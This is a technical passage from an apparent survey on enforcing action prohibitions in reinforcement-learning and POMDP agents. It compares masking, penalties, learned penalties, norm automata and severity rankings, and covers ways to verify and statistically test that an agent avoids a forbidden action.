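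The simplest way to avoid this problem is to leave the mask on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends doing so with safety filters, which block unsafe actions. In its tests on simulated robots, agents with a filter committed no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as agents without one. It advises using the most permissive filter available, which for a ban on f is one that blocks only f.

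### Useless actions and tempting ones

An invalid action in µRTS wastes a step and achieves nothing, so an agent that fully understood the game would avoid it even without a penalty. A typical prohibition is different because the forbidden action, such as forcing a door, may achieve a great deal.

A penalty of −0.01 worked on the small map because the agent had nothing to gain from invalid actions. The robot with a parcel worth 10 would ignore such a penalty, because its threshold is −5. When the agent can gain from a forbidden action, the designer may need a penalty comparable in size to the task rewards. In the game, a penalty of that size harmed learning the most.

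A single ban, however, leaves the agent much freer to explore. On the game's largest map, more than 99% of possible unit choices were invalid, whereas the robot can try three of its four actions without receiving the penalty for f. A large penalty should therefore interfere with the robot's learning far less than it did with learning in the game. The experiment did not include a case like this, so its returns are a poor guide to how much harm a penalty on one action does. Its result about removing the mask is more relevant, because the agent gets no correction for a masked action, whether that action is useless or tempting.

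### When avoidance spreads to other situations

Zabounidis and colleagues explain another way training without a mask can go wrong. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor towards a staircase, the only place where the action "descend" works. On the way, it sometimes tries to descend and gains nothing, so training lowers the score of that action. The network uses the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so the score of "descend" at the staircase also falls before the agent has ever been there.

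Their theorem applies to an action a that is invalid in every state the agent has visited but valid in an unvisited state s*. It has two conditions:

- In every visited state, the action is worse than the best valid alternative.
- The features that the network computes for s* overlap with those it computes for the visited states, so that lowering the action's score there also lowers it at s*.

If the agent has n actions that are equally likely at first, then after T updates:

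π_T(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K_T)/n

K_T is the total amount by which the updates have directly lowered the action's score at s*. Each reduction is proportional to the learning rate, the overlap in features, the probability of the action in the visited states and the size of its disadvantage there. A penalty increases the disadvantage, so it speeds up the suppression. But suppression can also occur without a penalty. In Craftax, one of the test games, invalid actions had a reward of zero.

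The theorem doesn't prove the claim by Zabounidis and colleagues that suppression grows exponentially with training steps. The bound is exponential in K_T, and each addition to K_T gets smaller as the action becomes rarer in the visited states. With plain gradient updates, as in the two-action example above, K_T grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of updates, so the bound falls much more slowly than an exponential. The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed during training, but in a deep network they change.

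The experiments nevertheless show strong suppression. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, so each action starts with a probability of about 0.023. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it was between about 0.5 and 1. In a second game, the agent had to open doors in a corridor and received a reward of −0.01 for each invalid action that used no game turn. The probability of opening a door when possible fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001.

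The effect on final performance was smaller. In Craftax, the largest network reached a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the agents without a mask did slightly better, at 19.2 compared with 18.9. Suppression therefore seems mainly to delay learning. The Craftax agents trained for a billion steps, 2,000 times as long as Huang and Ontañón's agents, so some of the penalised agents in the older experiment might also have recovered with more training.

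Whether the penalty's effect on other situations is harmful depends on the norm. Suppose the caregiver must never sing to a sated baby but may sing to a hungry one. If the baby is sated during most of the training, the penalty will also make the caregiver less likely to sing when the baby is hungry. If the norm is never to sing at all, this effect is useful because it makes the caregiver less likely to sing in situations it has not met in training.

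This benefit depends on f being the worse choice in most situations the agent visits. If ϱ is too weak and f is often the better choice, training raises the score of f, and the shared parameters can spread this increase to other situations.

Zabounidis and colleagues also removed the mask after training. The returns of the agents trained with it fell to −0.9 in Craftax, and from 0.9–1 to 0.1–0.3 in the corridor game. To fix this, they trained the network to predict which actions were valid in each state and used its predictions as a mask. The largest network then had a return of 43.2 in Craftax. A ban on f in every state doesn't need such predictions, because the mask is the same at every step.

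### Tuning several penalties at once

A designer who enforces several norms with penalties has to find weights that work together. Roy and colleagues tested how hard this is with an agent that had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for each combination of weights for 3 million steps.

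| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and terrain | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Marker, terrain and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

The marker requirement was easy to combine with the task, but the forbidden terrain was often in the way. Most of the 49 agents with two requirements either broke one of them or navigated poorly. One of the two successful agents had a weight of 0.1 for the marker and 2 for the terrain, and the other had 0.25 for the marker and 1 for the terrain. Each pair of weights had only one run, so chance may have influenced which agents succeeded.

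These results apply only partly to complete bans on actions. Roy and colleagues' requirements allow a certain rate of violations, and two of them concern the agent's situation, which it can't always control. With an exact solver, very large penalties do no harm as long as the agent always has a permitted action. In training, a penalty can be too large as well as too small, so the designer has to search for a range that works. Testing every combination of seven candidate weights per norm takes 7^k runs for k norms, whereas masking k actions requires no search.

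Roy and colleagues recommend adjusting the weight λ of each requirement automatically. They define the cost as 1 whenever the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so the designer can set the permitted rate directly. They warn that λ can become very large if the agent takes a long time to find acceptable behaviour, which makes training unstable.

A complete ban is especially prone to this problem. A softmax agent never stops taking f entirely, so with a cap of zero, λ keeps rising for as long as training continues. Roy and colleagues limit the weights by making the penalty weights and the main task's weight add up to 1. But as the ban's weight approaches 1, the task's weight approaches 0, and the agent stops improving at its task. They therefore add success at the task as a further requirement.

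### Estimating the penalty during training

Instead of choosing a penalty in advance, a designer can let the agent estimate one. The algorithm that Nangue Tasse and colleagues proposed in 2023 works as follows:

1. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received, R_MIN and R_MAX, and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, V_MIN and V_MAX. All four start at 0.
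2. After every step, it updates these records. V_MIN is never above R_MIN, and V_MAX is never below R_MAX.
3. It sets the penalty to R_MIN or V_MIN − V_MAX, whichever is lower.
4. If it has just entered an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with this penalty. It then learns from the reward in the usual way.

To forbid an action f with the algorithm, the designer can replace the reward with V_MIN − V_MAX whenever the agent takes f. The one-step test from earlier supports this, because its threshold cannot be lower than the lowest V₀ minus γ times the highest. If the agent's estimates cover the full range of V₀, V_MIN − V_MAX is at least as low as that bound, since V_MAX is never negative. In the door problem, the ordinary rewards range from −5 to 10. Once the agent has received both extremes, the penalty is −15 or lower, which is below the threshold of −5.

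Early in training, however, the estimates do not cover the full range. The robot that earns 10 per step inside a building and nothing outside begins with a penalty of 0, because every reward it has received so far is 0. Its highest estimated value rises towards 200 only after it has broken in and spent time inside. This lowers the penalty towards −200, which is enough because the threshold is −190. The robot therefore has to violate the norm to learn how large the penalty must be.

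Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algorithm in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without entering lava. A random action replaced the agent's chosen one on a quarter of its moves. The agent often ended up in the lava when the fixed penalty was small, and took longer to learn when it was large. The estimated penalty gave a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly. The agent learned a larger penalty when random moves were more frequent.

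Another experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with results averaged over ten runs. Three other algorithms, including two that tried to keep the cost of collisions at zero, earned higher returns but still collided relatively often. Training with the estimated penalty led to far fewer collisions but lower returns. The robot couldn't continue after a collision, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when an agent can carry on after a forbidden action.

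A newer version of the method uses the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) apply it to "unsafe transitions", which can include every use of a forbidden action. They report that the method adds no settings that need tuning and that agents learn safe policies in complex control tasks.

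The theorem behind the 2023 algorithm, which gives the bound for unsafe end states described earlier, contains an error. Under part (i), an optimal agent is as safe as possible if the reward for an unsafe end state is below the bound. Under part (ii), an optimal agent is always unsafe if that reward is above the bound, whatever the other rewards are.

A small change to the paper's example shows that part (ii) is false. In the simplest version, nothing is random and every step has a reward of −1. The unsafe end is one step away, and the safe end is two steps away. The bound of −2 is correct here because the safe route has a return of −2.

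Now suppose the two ends swap places. The bound is still −2, because the longest route and the range of rewards are unchanged. If entering the unsafe end has a reward of −1, like any other step, part (ii) implies that the optimal agent will go there. But the unsafe route now has a return of −2 and the safe route a return of −1, so the agent chooses the safe route, as it would for any negative reward at the unsafe end.

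Part (i) is the part that a designer needs in order to enforce a norm, and this example does not contradict it.

### Penalties for tool calls in language-model agents

Language-model agents can call tools such as calculators and search engines, and researchers have recently begun to penalise particular calls during training. In the four examples below, they do this to prevent wasteful calls. None bans a tool outright, but the reward functions show what a designer would have to change to ban one.

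*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call. A second language model judges whether the question requires the tool. If a designer used the same penalty to forbid web search altogether, the agent would still search whenever this raised its chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. For example, it would search if its chance of answering correctly was 30% without the tool and 90% with it. Since the answer is worth at most 1 point, any ϱ below −1 would be low enough to prevent this, as long as nothing else in the reward favours searching. A ban would also make the judge unnecessary, because every search would be a violation.

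*ARCHER* (2026) trains small language models and includes a separate reward for how they use a calculator. If the reference solution doesn't need the calculator, the model loses 0.2 of this reward for using it. Further calls after the first add no penalty, unlike under Nickles and Rettinger's rule. Malformed and failed calls also count, which would be useful for a ban because the model is penalised for trying to use the tool even if the call doesn't work.

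*LightSearcher* (2025) penalises excess searches only on questions that the model can answer correctly from its own knowledge. The reward decays exponentially with the number of excess searches, so each additional search lowers it by less than the one before. This decay may be reasonable for saving effort, but as a ban it would be weakest against an agent that breaks the norm repeatedly.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may discourage an agent from exploring tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. A designer who bans one tool wants the agent to avoid it, but the agent may also start to avoid permitted tools. A language model uses the same parameters to write every tool call, so a penalty for one tool could plausibly make the model less likely to call similar ones. A designer can check for this by comparing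 how often the agent uses each permitted tool with and without the penalty.

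## Prohibitions that depend on the state or cover more than one action

A uniform penalty on one action suits a ban on that action in every state, but many norms are narrower. For example, a designer may want to let a robot force a jammed door unless someone is standing behind it, or let a caregiver both sing to the baby and feed it, except in a certain order. Nor does such a penalty suit an agent that has to obey several norms at once.

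### Actions forbidden only in some states

To discourage the robot from forcing a door onto someone, the designer can enter the penalty only in the states where a person is behind the door, but must know which states those are. Nickles and Rettinger suggest labelling states with assertions that the agent knows to hold there. They want the labels for correcting beliefs, but the designer could also use them to identify where to enter the penalty.

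Suppose that forcing the door earns 10 if nobody is behind it and −100 if someone is, and that the robot can walk away for a reward of 0. If p is the probability that someone is there, the expected reward for forcing the door is:

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

At p = 0.05 this is 4.5, so the robot forces the door. As with the tiger's door, the penalty is weighted by p, so the robot walks away only if the penalty is larger than 10(1 − p)/p.

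| Probability that someone is there | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 990 |
| 0.001 | 9,990 |

No finite penalty is large enough for every belief, because the required size grows without limit as p approaches zero. With a penalty of −100, the robot forces the door whenever p is below a cut-off of about 0.09. The cut-off rises with the reward for forcing an unobstructed door. If that reward were 100, the cut-off would be 0.5, so a designer who raises the reward for deliveries also raises the risk that the robot will take.

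The norm "Never force a door when someone is behind it" leaves open what the robot should do when it is unsure whether anyone is there. Weighting the harm by its probability, as a negative reward does, is reasonable if the designer knows how bad the harm is, but not if the designer wants nothing to outweigh the norm.

### Choosing when to withdraw the action

Removing the action raises the same question, because the designer has to choose the belief at which the robot can no longer use it.

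A cut-off of zero is usually too strict. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.5 and has a sensor that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each clear reading divides the odds that someone is there by four, so p falls to 0.2, 0.06, 0.015 and 0.004. Because p never reaches zero, the robot could never force any door. A reward of minus infinity in the forbidden states has the same effect.

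With a cut-off of 1%, the robot can force the door after four clear readings, and the designer accepts up to one violation per 100 forced doors. This limit holds only if the model is accurate. If the robot calculates a probability of 1% when the true figure is 5%, it will break the norm five times as often as the designer expects.

A cut-off can also give the robot a reason to avoid information. Suppose the designer relies on a cut-off of 2% and drops the penalty, so that forcing the door earns 10 whether or not someone is there. At p = 0.015, an optimal robot forces the door without looking and earns 10. If it first took a free and perfectly accurate look, it would have a 1.5% chance of seeing someone and no longer being allowed to force the door, which would lower its expected reward to 9.85.

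Keeping the penalty of −100 alongside the cut-off fixes the problem in this example. Forcing the door without looking is then worth 8.35, while looking first is still worth 9.85.

In an ordinary POMDP, the optimal value is a convex function of the belief, and free information never lowers the agent's expected return. Neither holds once the cut-off makes the available actions depend on the belief, so the designer cannot simply pass the modified model to a standard exact solver.

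These difficulties disappear if the agent can observe the condition with certainty. Then p is always 0 or 1, and the designer can remove the action exactly when the norm forbids it.

### Three ways to forbid a sequence

Nickles and Rettinger's example of a forbidden sequence is one action performed twice, followed by another. For the caregiver, this could be a ban on singing twice in a row and then feeding the baby. Each action is allowed on its own, so penalizing either one in every state would forbid too much. The reward function cannot express the ban directly, because it depends only on the current state and action. Nickles and Rettinger propose three workarounds and criticize each.

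The first is to edit a finished policy. They assume that a solver has found the best policy without the norm and represented it as a finite-state machine, in which each node gives an action and each observation leads to another node. The designer then deletes the link that would complete the forbidden sequence. They point out that the agent can still start the sequence, and that it stops when it reaches the deleted link. They don't think sending it to a random node would be better. The caregiver would sing twice to a hungry baby and then have no plan for feeding it, although a policy made with the norm in mind could have stopped after one song.

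The second is to change how the agent values its beliefs. In the simplest version, the agent tracks which beliefs it could reach by singing twice, and avoids feeding the baby if it reaches one of them. Nickles and Rettinger call this "rather unconvincing", since it also intervenes only after the solver has finished. They prefer to lower the value of the beliefs that follow the whole sequence while the solver is running. The lower value carries back to earlier beliefs, which makes the agent less likely to start the sequence.

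However, different sequences can lead to the same belief. In *Crying Baby*, feeding always leaves the baby sated, so the caregiver has the same belief after singing twice and then feeding as after only feeding. Lowering the value of that belief would penalise every feed.

The third proposal applies to solvers that improve a policy in rounds. Each node of the policy has a value vector, and the designer lowers the vector of the node that the agent reaches by completing the forbidden sequence. Nickles and Rettinger assume that the next round will then produce a policy closer to the norm. The solver can easily build a new policy from the changed vectors, but Nickles and Rettinger say that only extensive experiments could show whether the method makes sense in practice. Lowering a node's vector may also penalize permitted sequences that lead to the same node. In addition, the solver recalculates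 the vectors from the unchanged rewards whenever it evaluates a policy, so the designer would have to lower them again in every round.

### Adding a memory to the state

A more reliable method is to include the agent's past actions in the state. For the caregiver, the state only needs to record whether the number of songs just sung in a row is zero, one, or at least two. With the baby's two states, this gives six states in total. The designer sets the reward for feeding to ϱ in the two states where that number is at least two.

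The caregiver always knows what it has done, so its belief about this part of the state is certain. The penalty therefore counts in full, even if the caregiver has no idea whether the baby is hungry.

The one-step test from earlier also works in the larger model. Instead of completing the forbidden sequence, the caregiver can ignore the baby for one step and then feed it. In the worst case, the rewards are −10 now and −15 at the next step, for a discounted total of −10 + 0.9 × (−15) = −23.5. Delaying all later rewards by a step can't lower the total, because no reward in the model is positive, so any ϱ below −23.5 is low enough. The designer can also remove feeding in the two states, since the caregiver always knows when it is in one of them.

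The disadvantage is that the model grows. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2016) measured this in *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* for a team of agents that guards a restricted area at sea and must intercept intruding boats before a deadline. Their algorithm adds a record of the active norms to each state and keeps only the combinations of state and record that can occur.

| Scenario | States without the record | States with the record | Time to build the model |
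|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 boats | 223 | 2,128 | 18 seconds |
| 2 agents, 3 boats | 781 | 28,360 | 738 seconds |
| 3 agents, 2 boats | 1,141 | 8,445 | 250 seconds |

A third boat increases the number of states much more than a third agent does, probably because each boat can trigger the deadline separately.

Agents are also less certain of a record of outside events than of a record of their own actions. If they have not noticed a boat, they don't know that a deadline is running. Their belief is then spread over several possible records, which again dilutes the penalty.

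### When penalties for several norms add up

If an agent has several norms, their penalties all enter the same sum, so the agent trades violations of one norm against violations of another. For example, the robot that loses 20 for forcing a door and 50 for blocking an escape route would rather block the route once than force three doors, even though blocking the route is more serious.

Discounting can similarly make a more severe violation preferable if it happens later. With γ = 0.95, blocking the route 20 steps from now counts as a loss of about 18, so the robot would choose to block the route then rather than force a door now.

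Gasparini and colleagues give the example of a penalty for disclosing a "Top Secret" document that is ten times the penalty for disclosing a "Secret" one. Disclosing ten Secret documents is then penalized as much as disclosing one Top Secret document, even if the designer considers a Top Secret disclosure worse than any number of Secret ones. A larger ratio only raises the number of Secret documents that equal one Top Secret document.

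Ranked objectives avoid this, because a less important norm can only break ties. A robot that ranks the escape route first will force open any number of doors to keep the route clear, whether the blockage would happen now or later. Nickles and Rettinger leave such rankings to future research.

### A theorem prover that decides when to punish

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) tested both weighted and ranked objectives on agents that could see the full state. The agents played a small version of Pac-Man in which eating frightened ghosts earned points. Under the norms, Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person.

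During training, a program translated each state and the norms into a logical theory. A theorem prover then checked whether the agent's action was forbidden, and the agent received a fixed penalty if it was. The designer therefore doesn't have to work out by hand which actions break the norms in which states.

Neufeld claims that the method works whatever the size of the penalty. This is true because the penalties form a separate objective. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's expected total penalty, so the same policies still have the fewest expected violations.

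The agent still has to combine this objective with its task, and the claim holds fully only if the agent ranks avoiding violations above the task. If it instead adds weighted penalties to the task rewards, a penalty of −1 with a weight of 300 is the same as a penalty of −300 with a weight of 1, so the designer has to choose a weight in place of a penalty. Neufeld calculates the weight with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues.

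The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. In some tests, a supervisor also used the theorem prover to block forbidden actions during play. The weighted and ranked agents learned the same policy.

| Training | Supervisor during tests | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task and norms | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
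| Task only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Task and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor almost eliminated the violations that remained after training on the norms, so most of them were avoidable, and the agents had failed to learn the best policy even in this small game. The supervisor did badly on its own because it interfered with a policy that took no account of the norms. Nickles and Rettinger's first proposal for sequences has the same weakness.

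In a larger maze, Neufeld's agents had to estimate values from a few features of the game instead of storing a value for every state. The weighted agent ate about 0.02 ghosts of each colour per game, compared with more than 0.8 for an agent without norms. The ranked agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not break a norm.

Under ranking, the task reward affects the choice only between actions with exactly equal expected violations. If every move carries a small risk of a violation and standing still carries none, the agent always stands still, whatever the task reward. A ban on one action in every state doesn't cause this problem, because all policies that avoid the action tie at zero violations.

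Neufeld's ranked method includes a threshold that could help. With a penalty of −1 and a threshold of −0.01, all actions with at most 0.01 expected violations would tie, and the agent would choose between them by task reward. Neufeld kept the threshold at zero. With any other threshold, the size of the penalty matters again. For example, if the threshold stayed at −0.01, a penalty of −10 would lower the permitted number of expected violations to 0.001.

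Results from the larger maze also showed that an agent can follow a conditional norm only if it can recognise the condition. When Neufeld changed the norms to permit eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the weighted agent still avoided both, because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. This is another way training can suppress a valid action. With separate features for the two colours, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

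As Neufeld acknowledges, a fixed penalty for any violation gives no guidance once a violation is unavoidable. Every available action then receives the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to choose the one that limits the damage. A fixed penalty therefore cannot properly handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when an agent has already broken another norm.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), the agent learns from feedback which facts create obligations and which obligation comes first when they conflict. For example, a delivery robot on a bridge might learn that rescuing a drowning person takes priority over not pushing someone into the water. Separate components then make the agent comply, so prohibitions need not be part of the reward.

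### Punishing violations without rewarding compliance

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives each norm its own penalty. For each norm, a small automaton reads the agent's states and actions and detects violations. Adding the automaton's state to the model gives the agent the memory it needs for norms about sequences and deadlines. The automata require less computation than a theorem prover that runs at every step, because their transitions fit in a table.

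They tested the method in a game where a merchant gathers wood and ore and takes them to market. One set of norms required the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5 for entering, and to give up its goods if bandits attacked it there, with a penalty of 120 for refusing. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area that it could have crossed to collect more resources. This worked because the automaton resets after a violation, so the merchant could be penalized again for entering the second area.

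The method modifies the restraining bolt, an earlier technique that rewards agents for satisfying a rule. Rewarding compliance can backfire when a norm applies only in some situations. A merchant agent that must not take wood from trees complies at every step it spends elsewhere, so it can collect rewards by wasting time.

Neufeld and colleagues calculate this for a small map with γ = 0.9. The reward for each compliant step must exceed 103.1, or the merchant will take the wood. It must also be below 60.0, or the merchant will stay in a dangerous area and keep making hopeless attempts to escape. No reward meets both conditions. If the merchant instead receives a penalty for taking wood, the penalty must still exceed 103.1, but it has no upper limit, because the merchant no longer earns anything by wasting time.

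The same approach can handle exceptions. In another test, the merchant received a penalty of 100 for taking wood from a tree, but also a reward of 100 if it had no wood yet. It took wood exactly once. The penalty and the reward have to stay equal. If someone reduced the penalty to 80 but left the reward at 100, the merchant would gain an extra 20 whenever it used the exception.

Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by trial and error. Because the penalties are added together, an agent can still trade one norm off against another. The researchers plan to resolve conflicts between norms by ranking them.

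### Severity levels for a team of agents

*Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning*, by Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, combines ranking with contrary-to-duty obligations in a POMDP with several agents that each make their own observations. In their example, a drone and a helicopter guard a harbour, sometimes with a patrol boat. The agents must intercept intruders or, failing that, report them. The drone should monitor the area and keep its location secret, and the helicopter must take over the monitoring if the drone stops.

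The designer only has to say which norms are more serious than others. An algorithm then ranks the possible situations. One situation is better than another if each norm broken only in the first is less serious than some norm broken only in the second. Having the drone intercept a boat while the helicopter monitors the area breaks two minor norms, so it is better than having nobody intercept the boat, which breaks one serious norm.

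Using the ranks as ordinary penalties would bring back the problem that penalties add up. The table compares three sequences of three states each, and ranks run from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

| Ranks of the states | Total if ranks are penalties | Preference by severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 1 | −8 | Third |
| 4, 4, 1 | −9 | Second |
| 4, 3, 3 | −10 | First |

Adding the ranks favours the only course that includes the worst state. Gasparini and colleagues instead give a state of rank k a reward of −ε^(Λ−k), where Λ is the worst rank and ε is an extremely small unknown quantity. If Λ is 6, a state of rank 6 has a reward of −1, a state of rank 5 has a reward of −ε, and so on. Because ε is so small, the total penalty for any number of states at one rank is less than the penalty for a single state at a worse rank.

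Under uncertainty, the planner first minimises the expected number of steps at the worst rank, then at the next, and so on. Avoiding minor violations therefore cannot outweigh even a small chance of a serious one. However, the ranking does not account for proportion, so the agents would accept 20 minor violations with certainty to reduce the chance of a serious one from 0.11% to 0.10%.

In 20-step simulations, changes to the planner reduced the average planning time in the hardest scenario from 7,609 to 3,236 seconds, with no significant difference in plan quality. With two agents and three boats, random policies spent an average of up to about 0.9 steps at the worst rank, while the planned policies spent almost none. But random policies are a weak baseline, and the planner doesn't guarantee a near-optimal solution.

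The model also has no reward for anything except complying with norms. A designer using it for a delivery robot would have to add the delivery task, for instance as an objective ranked below all the norms.

Gasparini and colleagues also point out that the planner counts states, not individual violations. Breaking two unrelated norms at once can therefore count as worse than breaking them one after the other, even if the designer considers both equally bad. Counting the violations at each level would fix this, but they don't see how such a count could reflect that ignoring a contrary-to-duty obligation is worse than breaking the original norm.

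## Checking that the agent does not take the forbidden action

A designer who can solve the model exactly can prove that no optimal policy uses the forbidden action f. Inspecting a stored policy can settle the question only for that policy, and test runs give statistical evidence rather than proof. These checks detect only f itself, so they miss an agent that avoids f but still causes the outcome the designer wanted to prevent.

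### Solving the model twice

The strongest check is to solve the model once with the penalty and once with f removed, then compare the optimal values at the starting belief b₀. If the value with the penalty, V*(b₀), is higher than the value with f removed, V₀(b₀), every optimal policy uses f, because no policy that avoids f can reach V*(b₀). If the two values are equal, at least one optimal policy avoids f, but a policy that uses f may also be optimal.

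Lowering ϱ by any positive amount δ breaks such a tie, so every optimal policy avoids f. The change lowers each policy's return by δN, which puts every policy that uses f below V₀(b₀), while the best policy without f still has return V₀(b₀).

In the door problem, the check fails at ϱ = −4 but succeeds at ϱ = −5, so any penalty below −5 is also low enough.

The result covers only beliefs the agent can reach from b₀, because a policy's return from b₀ does not depend on its actions at beliefs it never reaches. Suppose the designer runs the check at ϱ = −4 from a start where the robot is certain the door will open. Pushing the door and delivering the parcel earns 9 in both models, so the check succeeds. But a robot that starts in front of a jammed door earns 6 by forcing it and 5 by taking the detour, so it forces the door. To cover every start, the designer has to show that the two values are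 equal at every belief.

Solvers usually return values with some error, so the designer may know only that V*(b₀) is at most ε above V₀(b₀). The same argument then shows only that if the designer lowers ϱ by δ, an optimal policy has a violation count of at most ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10, the count is at most 0.001.

To find ε, the designer needs an upper bound on V*(b₀) and a lower bound on V₀(b₀). *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (Hansen, 2013, first presented in 1998) describes a search that calculates both kinds of bound for one starting belief. On a maze with 20 states, 6 actions and 8 observations, the search ran out of memory when the bounds were still 25.4 apart. With bounds that far apart, the designer could not detect a gain from f smaller than 25.4. An exact method ran for 20 hours on its third round of improvement without finishing. Computers are much faster now,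 but the amount of computation still grows very quickly with the size of the model.

### Inspecting a stored policy

Some solvers store the policy as a finite-state controller, and the designer can search its nodes for any that choose f. Nickles and Rettinger edit this kind of controller in their first proposal for forbidden sequences.

Finding such a node does not prove that the agent will use f, because the agent may never reach it. In one of Hansen's test problems, the best controller for a single starting belief has 5 nodes, while the controller for all starting beliefs has 14. Some links also depend on observations that cannot occur. For example, a controller might have the robot force the door if it is still outside after the detour, but the detour always gets the robot inside. The search should therefore follow pairs of a node and a state, starting from the states that b₀ allows and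 taking only steps with a positive probability. If it reaches no pair whose node chooses f, the violation count N is exactly zero.

If the search does reach one, the designer can calculate N by solving one equation for each pair of node i and state σ:

n_i(σ) = u_i + γ Σ T(σ, a_i, σ′) O(σ′, a_i, o) n_j(σ′)

Here a_i is the action at node i, u_i is 1 if that action is f and 0 otherwise, and j is the node that follows observation o. The sum runs over all resulting states σ′ and observations o. Hansen uses the same equations to evaluate a controller, with the reward in place of u_i. N is the average of n_i(σ) for the first node, weighted by b₀.

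For example, a caregiver who must never sing might have a controller with three nodes:

- Ignore the baby. If it cries, sing next. Otherwise, keep ignoring it.
- Sing. If the baby cries, feed it next. Otherwise, go back to ignoring it.
- Feed the baby, then go back to ignoring it.

Three nodes and two states give six equations. With γ = 0.9 and a baby that starts sated, solving them gives N ≈ 1.37. If ϱ is −20, the penalty therefore contributes about −27 to the controller's return.

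A controller may also choose actions at random. *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2012) evaluates such controllers by weighting each action by its probability at the node. To calculate N, the designer sets u_i to the probability of f and weights the later terms by the action probabilities.

A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible memory states and this method does not apply to it directly. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train such a network and then build a finite controller that imitates it. They evaluate the controller with Storm, a program for verifying probabilistic models, but can only estimate the network's value by simulation. Likewise, a designer can calculate N for the controller but only estimate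 it for the network. The calculation guarantees nothing about the network, because the controller is built from samples of the network's behaviour and may miss rare cases, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller.

### Finding where the forbidden action returns

A policy that passes these checks may fail after the model changes. New rewards do not affect a finished controller, but they can change the policy when someone solves the model again. The designer can prepare for this by varying the task rewards, the discount factor and the negative rewards for the alternative actions, solving the model each time, and recording which settings produce a policy that takes f.

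The table gives the results for some of the earlier examples. In each case, f is not worth taking at the original setting.

| Problem | Penalty value | Setting | Original | f returns when the setting exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | −8 | Cost of the detour | 5 | 8 |
| Door with the detour closed | −20 | Reward for delivery | 10 | 20 |
| Robot that earns 10 per step inside | −200 | Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.952 |
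| Tiger, two steps | −90 | Accuracy of listening | 0.85 | 0.91 |

In the third row, the penalty value is 10 points below the threshold, but a change in γ small enough to look like rounding makes breaking in worthwhile.

Varying one setting at a time can miss violations. With ϱ = −20 in the door problem, the robot obeys the norm if only the detour closes or only the delivery reward rises to 100. If both happen, the robot forces the door whenever the door is jammed, because this plan returns 89 and the best permitted plan returns 49.

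Testing only the two ends of a range of reward values can also miss violations. Suppose forcing a door has a reward of −5 and lets the robot deliver one parcel, while taking a longer route has a reward of −12 and lets it deliver two. If each parcel is worth 4, the robot does neither. If each is worth 8, it takes the longer route. But if each is worth 6, it forces the door. The penalty is easier to test, because making it more negative never increases violations.

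A change in the transition probabilities can also affect a finished controller. Hudák and colleagues extend their method to a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations, and use the program PAYNT to find the model in which a given controller does worst. If f has a reward of −1 and every other action 0, the worst model is the one with the most violations. A designer could use this to check one controller against many possible versions of a building.

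### Counting violations in test runs

The buyer of a trained agent may be able to see only its actions. For this situation, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the agent for many episodes, counting the failures, and calculating an upper limit on the true failure rate.

If the agent takes f in none of n independent episodes, the 95% upper limit on the share of episodes with a violation is:

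1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for side effects in small medical trials. For n = 3,000, the limit is just under 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no violation in 3,000 episodes would be about 5%. The limit is approximately 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three.

When there are violations, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which matches the earlier limit for zero violations. One violation in 3,000 episodes raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to about 0.21%. They reject the more common normal approximation because it is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1. For example, it gives an upper limit of exactly zero when there are no violations.

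A limit of 0.1% may still be too high. An agent that runs for 100,000 episodes could violate the norm in about 100 of them without contradicting the test result.

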